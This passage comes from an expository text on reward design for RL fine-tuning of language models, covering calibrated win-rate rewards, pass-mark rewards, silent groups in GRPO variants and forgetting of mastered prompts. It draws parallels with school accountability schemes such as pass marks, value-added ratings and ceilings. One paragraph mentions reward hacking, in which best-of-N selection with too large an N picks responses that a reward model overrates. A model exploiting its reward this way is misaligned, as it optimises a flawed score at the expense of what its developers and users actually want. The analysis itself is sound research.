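Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this the calibrated reward in *InfAlign*. Its average over a policy's responses is the policy's win rate, the chance that one of its responses outscores one from the reference policy. The reference policy has a win rate of one half on every prompt. Using ranks removes the scale of the scores as well as the arbitrary constant, because any transformation that preserves the order of the responses leaves their ranks unchanged.

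The slope of this reward is the density of reference responses at a given score. An improvement raises the reward a lot if it moves a response past many reference responses, and not at all if the response was already above them all. The reward therefore doesn't reflect the size of the lead. If all the reference responses to a prompt score within a tenth of a point of each other, a response a tenth of a point above the best of them gets the maximum reward of 1, although under the Bradley-Terry model annotators would prefer it to any given one of them at most 55% of the time. Dividing gains by a group's spread, as the original GRPO does, can also exaggerate small differences.

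The reference policy can give too many responses to list, so Balashankar and colleagues sampled 100 per prompt before training. Their error bound implies that, with 95% probability, all the estimated ranks on a prompt are within 0.14 of the true ones. They trained a PaLM 2 policy with PPO on these ranks. At a given KL distance, it had higher win rates than policies from several rival methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same on summaries. The judge was a larger PaLM 2 model whose judgments matched human preferences about 77% of the time.

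One can then apply a further function to the rank, and the best choice depends on how people will use the model. Some systems sample four responses and show the user only the best. A policy for such a system benefits more from an occasional excellent response than from consistently competent ones, so Balashankar and colleagues used exp(10C) as the reward, which makes an improvement at the 90th percentile raise the reward about 55 times as much as the same improvement at the median. For harmlessness, they worried about attackers who try repeatedly until the model gives a dangerous answer, so they used −exp(−10C), which gives the most weight to the worst responses. Compared with the best rival method, these functions raised the win rate by up to 3% for the best of four helpful responses, up to 8% for the best of four summaries and up to 5% for the worst of four responses on harmlessness.

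Win rates are used partly because annotators only compare pairs of responses. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that if this is the only data, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists at all. They study best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N responses and the one with the highest predicted reward is kept. With a well-chosen N, this method is optimal for win rate, under their assumptions about the quality of the generating model and the reward model. If N is too large, it still picks responses that the reward model overrates. So limiting a reward to the range from 0 to 1, as a win rate does, does not by itself prevent reward hacking, because the reward model can still rank responses wrongly.

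### A pass mark for each prompt

In one setting, a strict pass mark is the best possible reward, even though it looks crude. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) supposes that a developer may assign any reward between 0 and a cap B, and that the policy then moves to its KL optimum. The developer wants the policy's average true score to be as high as possible. The paper proves that the developer should give B to every response above a certain score and 0 to every response below it.

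Increasing one response's reward takes probability from all the others in proportion. This raises the policy's average score if the response scores above that average, and lowers it if the response scores below. Every response above the average should therefore get the maximum reward, and every response below it the minimum. The pass mark is the average score of the policy that this reward produces, so it differs between prompts and is higher than the reference policy's average wherever training has improved on it.

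The paper's motivating example is a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Training on those values with β = 1 raises the probability of the neutral response to only 23%, because the KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. Much larger rewards would raise it further, but they would also produce a large KL distance and a greater risk of reward hacking, so the paper imposes a cap.

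In practice a strict mark is brittle. A tiny error in the score can turn a 0 into a B, and responses on the same side of the mark all get the same reward. Wang, Lin and colleagues replaced it with a sigmoid centred on the mark, which they estimated from ten responses per prompt. Their tests left the model's parameters alone and used the reward to steer its choice of words as it wrote. On questions from the forum site Reddit, the open model Qwen3-8B had an average reward of 2.95 without steering. Two steering methods, ARGS and controlled decoding, gave these results:

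| Reward used for steering | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Raw score with a cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid centred on the starting model's average | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Sigmoid centred on the calculated mark | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The last two rows use the same curve with different baselines, so the difference between them comes from the baseline alone. The same reward model both steered the responses and scored them, so these figures could be inflated. As a check, GPT-4 compared the responses and, on average, rated the new method's as good as or better than the alternatives' in 67% to 70% of cases. Ties count in the new method's favour, so it would score above 50% even if it were only as good as the alternatives.

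The theorem is compatible with the case for the log-sigmoid because the two have different aims. Wang, Lin and colleagues take the scores at face value and maximise their average under a cap. The log-sigmoid treats a score as evidence that people would prefer the response, so extra points add little once that preference is nearly certain. The practical difference is largest for terrible responses, where an improvement to merely bad earns almost full credit under the log-sigmoid but none under a pass mark.

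### Schools paid by pass marks

Under No Child Left Behind, American schools faced penalties if too few of their pupils reached a fixed mark. A hypothetical district pays a teacher $500 for each pupil who scores at least 50. Three pupils have predicted scores of 25, 50 and 75, and their actual scores vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 10 points. Extra help that adds three points to a pupil's expected score earns the teacher about $59 on average for the middle pupil, whose chance of passing rises from 50% to 62%. The same help earns about $4 for the weakest pupil and about $2 for the strongest. The earlier bonus of $20 per point of gain would pay $60 for helping any of them.

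Teachers in Chicago appear to have responded to this kind of incentive. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied the city's schools after the district introduced test-based accountability in 1996 and after No Child Left Behind in 2002. Both reforms produced noteworthy increases in reading and mathematics scores among pupils in the middle of the achievement range, but not among the weakest. The pass marks varied in strictness by grade and year, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention toward pupils near whichever mark applied.

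Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic (2021), in *A Quantitative Framework for Analyzing the Distributional Effects of Incentive Schemes*, found the same pattern in North Carolina. They predicted each pupil's score from data collected before No Child Left Behind took effect there in 2002–03, then measured how much further scores rose for pupils at different distances from the pass mark. The improvement was largest for pupils predicted to score near the mark and declined on both sides. They did not observe teachers' effort directly, but they found no sign that changes in class sizes or in how pupils were assigned to teachers had caused the pattern.

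Value-added targets are an obvious remedy, because they set a separate mark for each pupil based on that pupil's earlier scores. If the three pupils in the example had targets of 25, 50 and 75, the same extra help would be worth $59 for each of them. Macartney and colleagues used their estimates to simulate replacing a fixed pass mark with such targets at the same total cost. The inequality of test scores fell by as much as 90%, because teachers had reason to give every pupil a similar amount of effort. Keeping a fixed mark but paying larger bonuses for weaker pupils did much less, cutting the variance of scores by 7.8% and the gap between black and white pupils by 7%.

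The 90% figure is a simulated upper limit, not a result observed in schools. In the same simulations, a fixed mark below the 40th percentile of predicted scores can serve policymakers better than value-added targets if they care enough about inequality, because it concentrates effort on the weakest pupils. A developer who wants to eliminate a model's worst responses could similarly choose a low pass mark.

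Value-added pay can also bring back a cut-off for schools rather than pupils. From 1996–97, North Carolina paid a bonus to a school's principal and all its teachers if the school's average growth reached a target. A point of growth counted the same whichever pupil it came from, so teachers had no reason to favour the pupils in the middle. But the bonus still depended on whether the school as a whole reached the target. Suppose a school's average growth varies by about one point from year to year for reasons its teachers cannot control. Half a point of extra growth raises its chance of a bonus by 19 percentage points if it expects to land exactly on the target, but by only half a percentage point if it expects to fall three points short.

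## Cases with no room to improve

On the easy prompt in the running example, the reference policy succeeds 95% of the time, so even a perfect policy can beat it by only 0.05 on average. If the reference policy never failed, a correct answer would have a gain of 0 and a wrong one a gain of −1. No policy could then average above 0, but a policy that got worse would still be penalized in full. If its success rate fell from 100% to 80%, its average gain would drop by 0.2, the same as its average raw reward.

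The opposite extreme is a prompt that the reference policy never solves. A wrong answer gets a gain of 0 and a correct one gets +1, so solving it is worth as much as solving any other prompt. But training can only reinforce a correct answer after the policy has produced one, and that may take thousands of attempts.

### Silent groups

Both extremes cause trouble for GRPO, which compares each response only with the others in its group. If all the responses to a prompt are correct, the group's mean is 1 and every gain is zero. If all are wrong, the mean is 0 and every gain is again zero. Either way the group is silent, and the policy learns nothing from its rewards. (With a frozen baseline of 0.95, by contrast, eight correct responses would each have a gain of 0.05 and still give the policy a small push.)

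Suppose the policy succeeds with probability p and the G responses in a group are independent. All of them are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so

probability of a silent group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

At the start of training, with eight responses per group, this comes to about 66% on the easy prompt, 0.8% on the medium one and 66% on the hard one. The easy and hard prompts have the same percentage because swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged.

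*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. It uses each problem's success rate over 64 attempts by the open model Llama-3.1-8B.

| Responses per group | Silent groups, easy or hard prompt | Silent groups, medium prompt | Silent groups, Big-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 12.5% | 59% |
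| 8 | 66% | 0.8% | 44% |
| 16 | 44% | 0.003% | 32% |
| 32 | 19% | about 0 | 23% |
| 64 | 4% | about 0 | 17% |

Larger groups help less on Big-Math than on the easy and hard prompts because Llama solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none. Bay and Yearick conclude that these 11.2% would give no training signal at any group size. The true share is probably a little lower, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

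Actual training can produce an even larger share of silent groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analysed the logs of a standard GRPO run on MATH, another set of mathematics problems, with eight responses per group. Of 16,882 training steps, 59% produced silent groups. The share rose from 54% early in the run to 62% late, as one would expect if the policy was learning to solve more of the problems in all eight responses.

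With few prompts, learning may not start at all. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on 30 safety prompts that showed no learning, though GRPO did learn once the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. The smaller run would have returned to each prompt about 80 times, and a harmful request could easily have drawn eight refusals, all with full marks. GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical scores. The researchers did not record how many groups were like this, so the explanation is plausible but unmeasured.

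### Three treatments of the spread

A group's spread is the standard deviation of its rewards. With k correct responses out of G, it is

s = √( k(G − k) ) / G

The spread is zero in a silent group and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the responses are correct. It also determines how strongly the group pushes the policy. In the earlier one-parameter example, a correct response pushes the parameter by its gain times 1 − p, and a wrong one by its gain times −p. The gains here are 1 − k/G and −k/G, so the average push is

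(k/G)(1 − k/G)(1 − p) + (1 − k/G)(k/G)p = (k/G)(1 − k/G) = s²

Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, which leaves a push of s². The original GRPO also divides each gain by the spread, which leaves a push of s. DAPO, a later variant, divides by the spread too, but it discards every group whose spread is zero and samples replacements. Bay and Yearick prove that the same factors apply in a full language model, where they multiply the difference between the average gradients of the correct and the wrong responses.

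| Correct responses out of eight | Spread | Push in Dr. GRPO | Push in GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Replaces the group |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.33 | Same as GRPO |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.43 | Same as GRPO |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Same as GRPO |

Division by the spread favours prompts near the extremes. A group with one correct response gets 44% of the push of an evenly split group in Dr. GRPO, but 66% in GRPO. In very large groups the spread approaches √(p(1 − p)), and GRPO in effect multiplies each point of improvement in the success rate by

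weight = 1 / √( p(1 − p) )

The weight is 2 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and about 4.6 for one at 5% or 95%. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the policy's objective, while subtracting the mean does not. With very large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate. By that measure, raising a success rate from 5% to 10% is worth almost twice as much as raising one from 50% to 55%. A policy that solves every prompt is best on both measures, but when progress on one prompt comes at the expense of another, the best policy can differ between them.

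The tilt is milder at ordinary group sizes, because silent groups are most common on the prompts that the division favours. Bay and Yearick calculate that in very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% supply 13.9% of the total push on Big-Math without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated run with eight responses per group, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. They also calculate that GRPO needs 11 responses to achieve 95% of its large-group push on the medium prompt, but 69 on the easy or hard one.

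### How much the choice matters in practice

The simulated run covered 6,000 prompts with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest averaged a 99% success rate with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. DAPO was fastest per step but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Some of GRPO's lead may come from larger steps, since it divides by a standard deviation no larger than 0.5, which at least doubles every update. Each prompt also had its own parameter, so unlike in a language model, progress on one prompt could not help or harm another.

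The differences were much smaller in a real model. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained OLMo-2, an open model with one billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Four variants of GRPO, each run twice for 80 steps, ended with average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%. Two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in its two runs, against 52.6% for the standard method. That small lead could have another cause, because Dr. GRPO also changed how training adjusts for response length.

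### Prompts that the policy almost never solves

The wording of the prompt made far more difference in Hou's experiments. Without worked examples, OLMo-2 answered 0.08% of the questions correctly. At that rate, 99.4% of eight-response groups give no training signal because every answer is wrong. A run of 200 steps would have sampled 6,400 groups, only about 40 of them with mixed results. Adding three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3% and the share of mixed groups to 80%. Hou also trained the model on the bare questions. From a starting rate of 0.23%, one run climbed to 8.9% and the other reached only 1.3%, because a few lucky answers dominated what each run learned.

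With eight responses per group, most groups give no gradient once the success rate drops below about 8%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives this kind of threshold and reports that 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point of training.

A lack of mixed groups does not fully explain why hard prompts improve slowly, though. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), prompts classed as unlearnable produced an average of 2.14 mixed groups per run, against 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. But each of the 156 prompts examined produced a mixed group in at least one of the five runs, and 35 of them produced at least as many as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly. Dividing by the spread did not hold them back either. When they produced mixed groups, the division enlarged their gains about 17% more than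 those of easy prompts.

Several methods are designed to learn from groups in which every answer is wrong. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared four of them on two small models. One adjusts the zero gains according to how uncertain the model was about each word, and another penalises wrong answers more when the model was confident in them. Both stayed close to ordinary GRPO, which is unsurprising because eight wrong answers contain little information about what a correct one would look like. The other two, which train the model on solutions from a stronger model, did better than GRPO on image tasks but worse on text and video.

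### Are mastered prompts neglected?

Two-thirds of the groups on the easy prompt produce no push, but under Dr. GRPO the mixed groups push hard enough to make up for nearly all of them. The average push on the easy prompt is 0.042, an eighth less than the 0.0475 from raw rewards, and the push on the medium prompt shrinks by the same eighth. The easy prompt's average is small because there is little left to gain, which suggests that GRPO doesn't neglect what the policy already does well.

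A decline also restores the prompt's influence on training. If the success rate falls from 95% to 80%, the share of silent groups drops from 66% to 17% and the average push more than triples, to 0.14. But this happens only if the prompt is still in the training data.

DAPO's filter mostly leaves this protection in place. It discards silent groups, which would have produced no reward-based update anyway, and the prompt can return on a later pass through the data. Permanently dropping a mastered prompt removes the protection, because the policy is no longer penalized for getting it wrong, while training on other prompts still changes the parameters that its answer depends on. *ExGRPO* (2025) describes a less drastic method, which keeps a store of partly solved prompts to train on again and removes a prompt from the store once all the sampled responses are correct. The method also draws prompts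 from the full dataset, so a removed prompt can come up again.

Discarding a silent group can also remove its KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 problems that it had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. Because there were no gains to learn from, the KL penalty dominated the updates, and the silent groups mainly kept the policy close to the reference policy. DAPO has no KL penalty, and nothing prevents the model's answers to mastered prompts from changing between visits.

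Some forgetting occurs. Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPO*, switched off DAPO's filter and tracked mastered prompts, those with 16 correct responses out of 16. These eventually made up about a quarter of each batch. One training step later, the policy's accuracy on them was about 95%. Part of that drop would probably appear even if the policy had not changed. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, prompts with 16 correct responses would average only 94% on a second sample from the same policy. Actual rates cluster near the extremes, so the effect is smaller, but not zero.

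Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that handles images and text. Starting from one saved version of the model, they returned the same mastered prompts to training either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the share of prompts that still got perfect results fell below the share for prompts returned immediately. Both groups had the same starting model and prompts, so a lucky first measurement cannot explain the gap.

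Qin and colleagues then built regular review into training. Their method keeps a queue of mastered prompts, which supply about 2% of the prompts used in training. Of 1,275 reviews, 269 produced a mixture of correct and wrong answers, though some would have done so without any forgetting. Adding review raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 60.25 to 64.06 with GRPO and from 61.02 to 64.46 with DAPO. But reviewing prompts chosen at random from all those the model had already seen raised GRPO's score to 62.92. So about 70% of GRPO's improvement came from revisiting old prompts of any kind rather than from repairing lost mastery.

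With GRPO, the score was 62.83 when reviews made up about 10% of training prompts, which was lower than at 2% but still higher than without review. Qin and colleagues suggest that the extra reviews may have displaced new prompts.

Two other papers show losses, but neither compares filtered with unfiltered training. *RLoop* (2025) found that as training goes on, a policy's rate of forgetting problems catches up with its rate of learning new ones. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) followed a small DeepSeek model through DAPO training. By step 300, newly solved questions no longer made up for lost ones on five of six benchmarks, although the model could still solve most of the questions it had solved originally. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning harms a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. Based on its experiments, the paper attributes this to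 training on the model's own recent responses, and GRPO did about as well without a KL penalty as with one. Losing the KL penalty on discarded groups may therefore matter less than it seems. Permanently retiring prompts looks riskier than DAPO's temporary filter, but no experiment here compares the two.

### Ceilings on school tests

Tests have a highest score too, and some educators believe that pupils near it have "no room to grow", which would lower their teachers' ratings. This is a fair complaint about raw gains. Coe (2025) examined an English reading test with too few hard questions for the strongest pupils. In one analysis of classes of ten- and eleven-year-olds, if the highest- and lowest-attaining groups had learned the same amount, the top group's gain in marks would have been only 64% as large as the bottom group's.

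A value-added model can avoid this penalty because it predicts scores from the results of similar pupils who faced the same ceiling. Suppose pupils who scored at least 95 out of 100 last year average 97 this year. A teacher whose pupils also average 97 has a value-added of zero, however little their marks have risen. But no teacher of such pupils can get more than +3. If two classes would have averaged 105 and 120 on a longer, harder test, both average 100 on this one, and both teachers get +3. A pupil with full marks may have learned a great deal that the test didn't measure, whereas a correct answer to a pass/fail prompt leaves nothing to improve.

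Resch and Isenberg (2018), in *How do Test Scores at the Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?*, found this pattern in real scores. When few pupils overall reached the ceiling, a teacher could still get a high rating even if many of the class had reached it the year before. When Resch and Isenberg simulated a much lower ceiling, the ratings of teachers with high-achieving pupils moved toward the middle of the distribution, not the bottom.

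This result depends on predictions that account for the maximum score. A straight line fitted to all pupils might predict 102 for someone who scored 98 last year, and then even full marks would count as a loss. In model training, the frozen baseline never exceeds the maximum reward, because it is an average of rewards that the reference policy earned on the same prompt.

Koedel and Betts (2009), in *Value-Added to What?*, measured how low a ceiling on test scores must be to seriously distort teachers' ratings. They used the mathematics scores of 30,354 fourth-grade pupils in San Diego, taught by 596 teachers, on a test with no visible ceiling. They then imposed an artificial maximum score, lowered it in stages and recalculated the ratings each time. The table gives results from their simplest model.

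| Maximum score set at this percentile of fourth-grade scores | Correlation with original ratings | Share of variation in ratings due to estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| No artificial ceiling | – | 11% |
| 95th | 0.99 | 11% |
| 90th | 0.98 | 11% |
| 75th | 0.94 | 13% |
| 50th | 0.85 | 17% |
| 33rd | 0.77 | 24% |

The ratings barely changed even when a quarter of pupils got the maximum score. They changed much more under the lowest ceiling, which gave about two-thirds of pupils full marks. Koedel and Betts chose this ceiling to resemble a Texas minimum-competency test, designed to check basic skills. Across their three models, only 49% to 56% of the teachers originally in the top fifth stayed there, and 14% to 17% dropped below the 60th percentile.

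Teachers at more advantaged schools fell in the rankings under this ceiling, which seems at odds with the finding that ratings shrink toward the middle. The straight-line predictions in Koedel and Betts's models may be part of the reason. When Koedel and Betts rated whole schools with a model that allowed for the ceiling, the correlation with the original ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.90. The problem may be worse elsewhere than in San Diego, where strong and weak pupils were fairly well mixed across classes. Where schools separate them more, a ceiling affects some teachers far more than others.

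Correcting for a ceiling is difficult because the ceiling rarely starts at one known score, so Koedel and Betts recommend using a different test when the ceiling is severe. They also mention rating teachers only on pupils below the ceiling, if administrators are willing to give weaker pupils more weight. If pupils who reached the ceiling the year before were excluded, a teacher's rating would no longer suffer if those pupils fell behind. Permanently retiring mastered prompts has the same drawback.

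Resch and Isenberg (2014), in *How Do Test Scores at the Floor and Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?*, found that pupils with the lowest possible score in one year also scored at or near the bottom, on average, in other years, so those scores contain real information. They may still be imprecise. The National Research Council's *Getting Value Out of Value-Added* (2010) reports that measurement error at the ends of a test's scale can be up to ten times as large as in the middle. Still, a teacher can explain a method to a pupil who has never got a question right, whereas under GRPO the policy must first find a correct answer by itself.

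## Noisy baselines, regression to the mean and unstable ratings

Measurement error is largest at the ends of a test's scale, but no part of the scale is free of it. A teacher's rating averages the results of perhaps 25 pupils, and a group baseline averages a handful of responses. Either can come out too high or too low by luck:

measured average = true value + noise

The true value is the average that an unlimited number of pupils or responses would give. If the noise is unrelated to the true value, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up. Reliability is the share of the total that comes from true differences:

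reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

Suppose the true value-added of a district's teachers has a standard deviation of 2 points, and individual pupils' results vary around it with a standard deviation of 12 points. In a class of 24, averaging cuts the variance of the noise from 144 to 144/24, or 6. The variance of the true values is 4, so the reliability is 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. It would be 0.25 with 12 pupils and 0.67 with 72. If true values don't change between years, reliability is also the expected correlation between one year's ratings and the next.

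Suppose the district sends the lowest-rated fifth of these teachers on a course that has no effect. Their ratings average −4.4 points, but on average only 40% of that shortfall is real and the rest is bad luck. Their true value-added averages −1.8 points, and their ratings the following year will average the same. Because of this regression to the mean, the course will appear to have raised their results by more than two and a half points, and the highest-rated fifth will appear to decline by the same amount.

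Regression to the mean happens even when all the prompts are equally difficult for the policy. If a policy has a 50% success rate on each of 1,000 prompts and a developer samples four responses to each, about 60 prompts will get four wrong answers. On a second sample, the policy will solve those prompts half the time.

### Why small schools come top and bottom

*The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) examined the ratings that states were giving schools. The median American elementary school had only 69 pupils per grade, so the 95% confidence interval for a grade's average score stretched from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of schools of that size.

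Kane and Staiger used fourth-grade mathematics scores from North Carolina to separate lasting differences between schools from temporary ones. They correlated each school's results with its own results one to five years later. The correlation dropped sharply after one year and then faded slowly. They attributed the slow fading to real change, such as staff turnover, and the initial drop to one-off causes, such as an unusual group of pupils or a dog barking outside during the test. The table shows the share of the variance between schools that came from one-off causes.

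| Measure of a school | Smallest fifth of schools | Largest fifth of schools |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27% | 13% |
| Average gain since the previous grade | 56% | 34% |
| Change from last year's average score | over 80% | over 60% |

Subtracting a baseline removes lasting differences between schools' intakes, as it should, but it leaves the noise, which then makes up a larger share of what remains.

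A second test gave a similar result. If scores were pure noise, this year's change and next year's change would have a correlation of −0.5, because this year's luck raises the first and lowers the second. If every change were permanent, the correlation would be zero. The actual correlation for average mathematics scores was −0.37, which implies that 74% of the variance in yearly changes was temporary. For average gains, the correlation was −0.45, which implies that 90% was temporary.

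These errors mattered because North Carolina singled out extreme results. Each year from 1997 to 2000, the state honoured the 25 schools with the largest average growth. Almost 28% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won this award at least once, compared with 1.2% of the largest tenth. Small schools were no better on average, but their average mathematics gains had more than four times the variance. They were also more likely to be at the bottom, and all but one of the elementary schools to which the state sent an assistance team were among the smallest 40%. Kane and Staiger suggest giving separate prizes to schools of different sizes, or setting the threshold near the middle of the distribution so that large schools can also reach it.

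Early drafts of the No Child Left Behind Act would have penalised schools that failed to improve in reading and mathematics every year. Other states envied North Carolina's results. The share of its pupils proficient in mathematics rose from 55% to 70% between 1994 and 1999, yet fewer than 2% of its schools improved in both subjects five years in a row. Congress rewrote the rule after an early analysis showed that nearly every US school would have failed it at least once in five years.

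### A programme that seemed to work before it existed

Chile's 900 Schools Program gave extra help to publicly funded schools with low average scores on a 1988 fourth-grade test. From 1990 it gave them building repairs and textbooks, and later teacher training and after-school tutoring. By 1992 their scores had risen 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations more than those of other schools, and the programme won wide praise.

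Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2003), in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions*, tested how much of this was regression to the mean. They took 1,565 schools with scores from both 1984 and 1988, before the programme began, and labelled the lowest-scoring fifth in 1984 as "treated". By 1988 these schools had gained 3.5 points more in mathematics than the rest, almost exactly the real programme's apparent effect between 1988 and 1992.

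The gap between the schools that later joined the programme and the others shows the same pattern. It was about 10 points in 1984, rose to 14 in 1988, when the government chose the schools, and was back to 10 in 1990. The government had chosen many schools that were having an unusually bad year.

To find the real effect, Chay and colleagues compared schools just below the cut-off score with schools just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. These schools had nearly the same scores in 1988, so luck should have affected them about equally, but most of those below the cut-off got the programme and those above it did not. The comparison showed no effect by 1990 and an improvement of about 0.2 standard deviations by 1992, much less than people had thought. Officials had exempted some schools below the cut-off, mainly small and rural ones, but the estimates were similar in regions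 where nearly all the larger urban schools followed the rule.

### How much do teachers' ratings change from year to year?

A single teacher has fewer pupils than a school, so teachers' ratings are likely to be even less stable. *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues, 2009) measured this for mathematics teachers in five large Florida districts, excluding teachers with fewer than 15 pupils in a year. The correlation between one year's ratings and the next was between 0.2 and 0.5 in elementary schools and between 0.3 and 0.7 in middle schools.

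Sampling error, meaning the luck of which pupils a teacher has and how they do on test day, accounted for 30% to 60% of the variation in ratings. Lasting differences between teachers made up about half of the remainder in elementary schools and 70% in middle schools. The rest came from things that affect a whole class for a year, such as a disruptive pupil, a good match between the lessons and the test, or a real change in the teacher's performance. Larger classes would reduce only the sampling error. Averaging over several years reduces both the sampling error and the yearly changes, but may hide a real improvement or decline.

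McCaffrey and colleagues also collected earlier results on how far teachers move in the rankings from one year to the next.

| District | Lowest group: stayed / rose far | Highest group: stayed / fell far |
|---|---|---|
| A district in Tennessee (quarters) | 40% / 30% | nearly 50% / about 30% |
| Chicago (quarters) | 36% / 35% | 57% / 20% |
| San Diego (fifths) | 30% / 31% | 35% / 30% |

Here "far" means into the opposite half of the ranking, or the opposite two-fifths in San Diego. If ratings were random, 25% of teachers would stay in their quarter and 50% would move to the other half. The ratings clearly contain information, but a district that acted on each year's results would treat many teachers differently from one year to the next. The San Diego figures compare teachers within the same school and adjust for fixed differences between pupils. Without those adjustments, ratings were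 more stable, with 43% of teachers staying in the lowest fifth and 50% in the highest. Raw class averages would be more stable still, because teachers tend to get similar pupils every year, so greater stability does not make the simpler ratings better.

Schochet and Chiang (2013), in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, estimated how often such ratings would lead to a wrong decision. A system that compares upper elementary teachers with the average can flag a teacher who is really average or overlook one who really differs. They put the likely rate of these errors at about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three, so tripling the data removes less than a third of them.

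### Shrinkage, and what it costs teachers with few pupils

Statisticians can reduce these errors by treating a noisy rating with more caution. Empirical Bayes shrinkage pulls each rating toward the overall average:

shrunken rating = overall average + reliability × (measured rating − overall average)

The method is "empirical" because it estimates reliability from the data. In the invented district, a measured rating of +6 becomes +1.5 for a teacher with 12 pupils, +2.4 with 24 and +4 with 72. Each adjusted rating is the best guess of the teacher's true value-added, given the measured rating and the number of pupils.

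Kane and Staiger (2001), in *Improving School Accountability Measures*, applied this method to schools. Less than half the variance in schools' average reading gains between fourth and fifth grade came from lasting differences. Their version also used results from earlier years and gave the past more weight when a single year was unreliable. In a later paper, they report that such estimates more than doubled the share of the variation in future results that a forecast could explain. Simple averages over several years usually achieved more than half of that improvement.

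Shrinkage makes ratings more accurate on average, but it does not affect every teacher equally. Suppose the district pays a bonus for a rating of +3 or more. The table shows each teacher's chance of getting the bonus.

| Pupils | Average teacher: measured rating | Average teacher: shrunken rating | Excellent teacher (true value +4): measured rating | Excellent teacher: shrunken rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
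| 12 | 19% | under 0.1% | 61% | 1% |
| 24 | 11% | 0.1% | 66% | 8% |
| 72 | 2% | under 0.1% | 76% | 36% |

Without shrinkage, an average teacher with a small class has nearly a one-in-five chance of an undeserved bonus. Shrinkage leaves an excellent teacher with a small class almost no chance of earning a bonus, and it also protects a poor teacher with few pupils from a penalty. Lowering the threshold for a bonus would help excellent teachers, but those with more pupils would still have an advantage.

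These problems may be worse in poor areas. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank critical of high-stakes value-added ratings, points out that pupils in schools serving disadvantaged children often move during the year, which leaves a small and less representative sample.

### The case for using noisy ratings anyway

Brookings' *Evaluating Teachers* defends a role for value-added in personnel decisions. It separates that question from whether newspapers should print teachers' ratings, as the *Los Angeles Times* did in 2010. Professionals in many fields receive unpublished evaluations that affect their careers. McCaffrey and colleagues found the stability of teachers' ratings consistent with that of productivity measures in other occupations.

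Defenders of value-added ratings argue that a district has to decide whom to promote, train or dismiss in any case, so the ratings should be judged by whether another method would predict better. Years of service and advanced degrees can be measured exactly, but they hardly affect pupils' learning, so they are less useful than a noisy measure of something that does. In the invented district, where the ratings' reliability is only 0.4, pupils of the highest-rated fifth of teachers would outscore pupils of the lowest-rated fifth by 3.5 points the following year, after adjusting for their predicted scores. With a method whose correlation with the following year's results was 0.2, the gap would be only 1.8 points.

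This is a good argument for considering the ratings, especially over several years and alongside other evidence, but a weaker one for automatic penalties. A district that uses a rating with a 25% error rate can make better decisions on average and still seriously harm the teachers it misclassifies.

### Few responses per prompt

A developer could measure a policy's success rate on a prompt almost exactly by sampling thousands of responses, but generating text takes up much of the compute used in training. Zeng and colleagues report that even large-scale training often uses 16 or fewer responses per prompt, and many published recipes use two, four or eight. On a prompt with a 50% success rate, the average of four pass/fail rewards has a standard deviation of 0.25, so measured rates of 25% and 75% are common.

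Zeng and colleagues' remedy is shrinkage. They draw on a result that the statisticians James and Stein published in 1961. If one estimates three or more averages at once, pulling them all toward a common value gives a smaller total error than leaving them alone. The proof assumed bell-shaped noise, so Zeng and colleagues derived a version for rewards of any distribution. For a response to one of n prompts in a batch, with m responses per prompt, their baseline is

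baseline = (1 − λ) × average reward of the other responses to this prompt + λ × average reward on the other prompts

and the weight that minimises the squared error is

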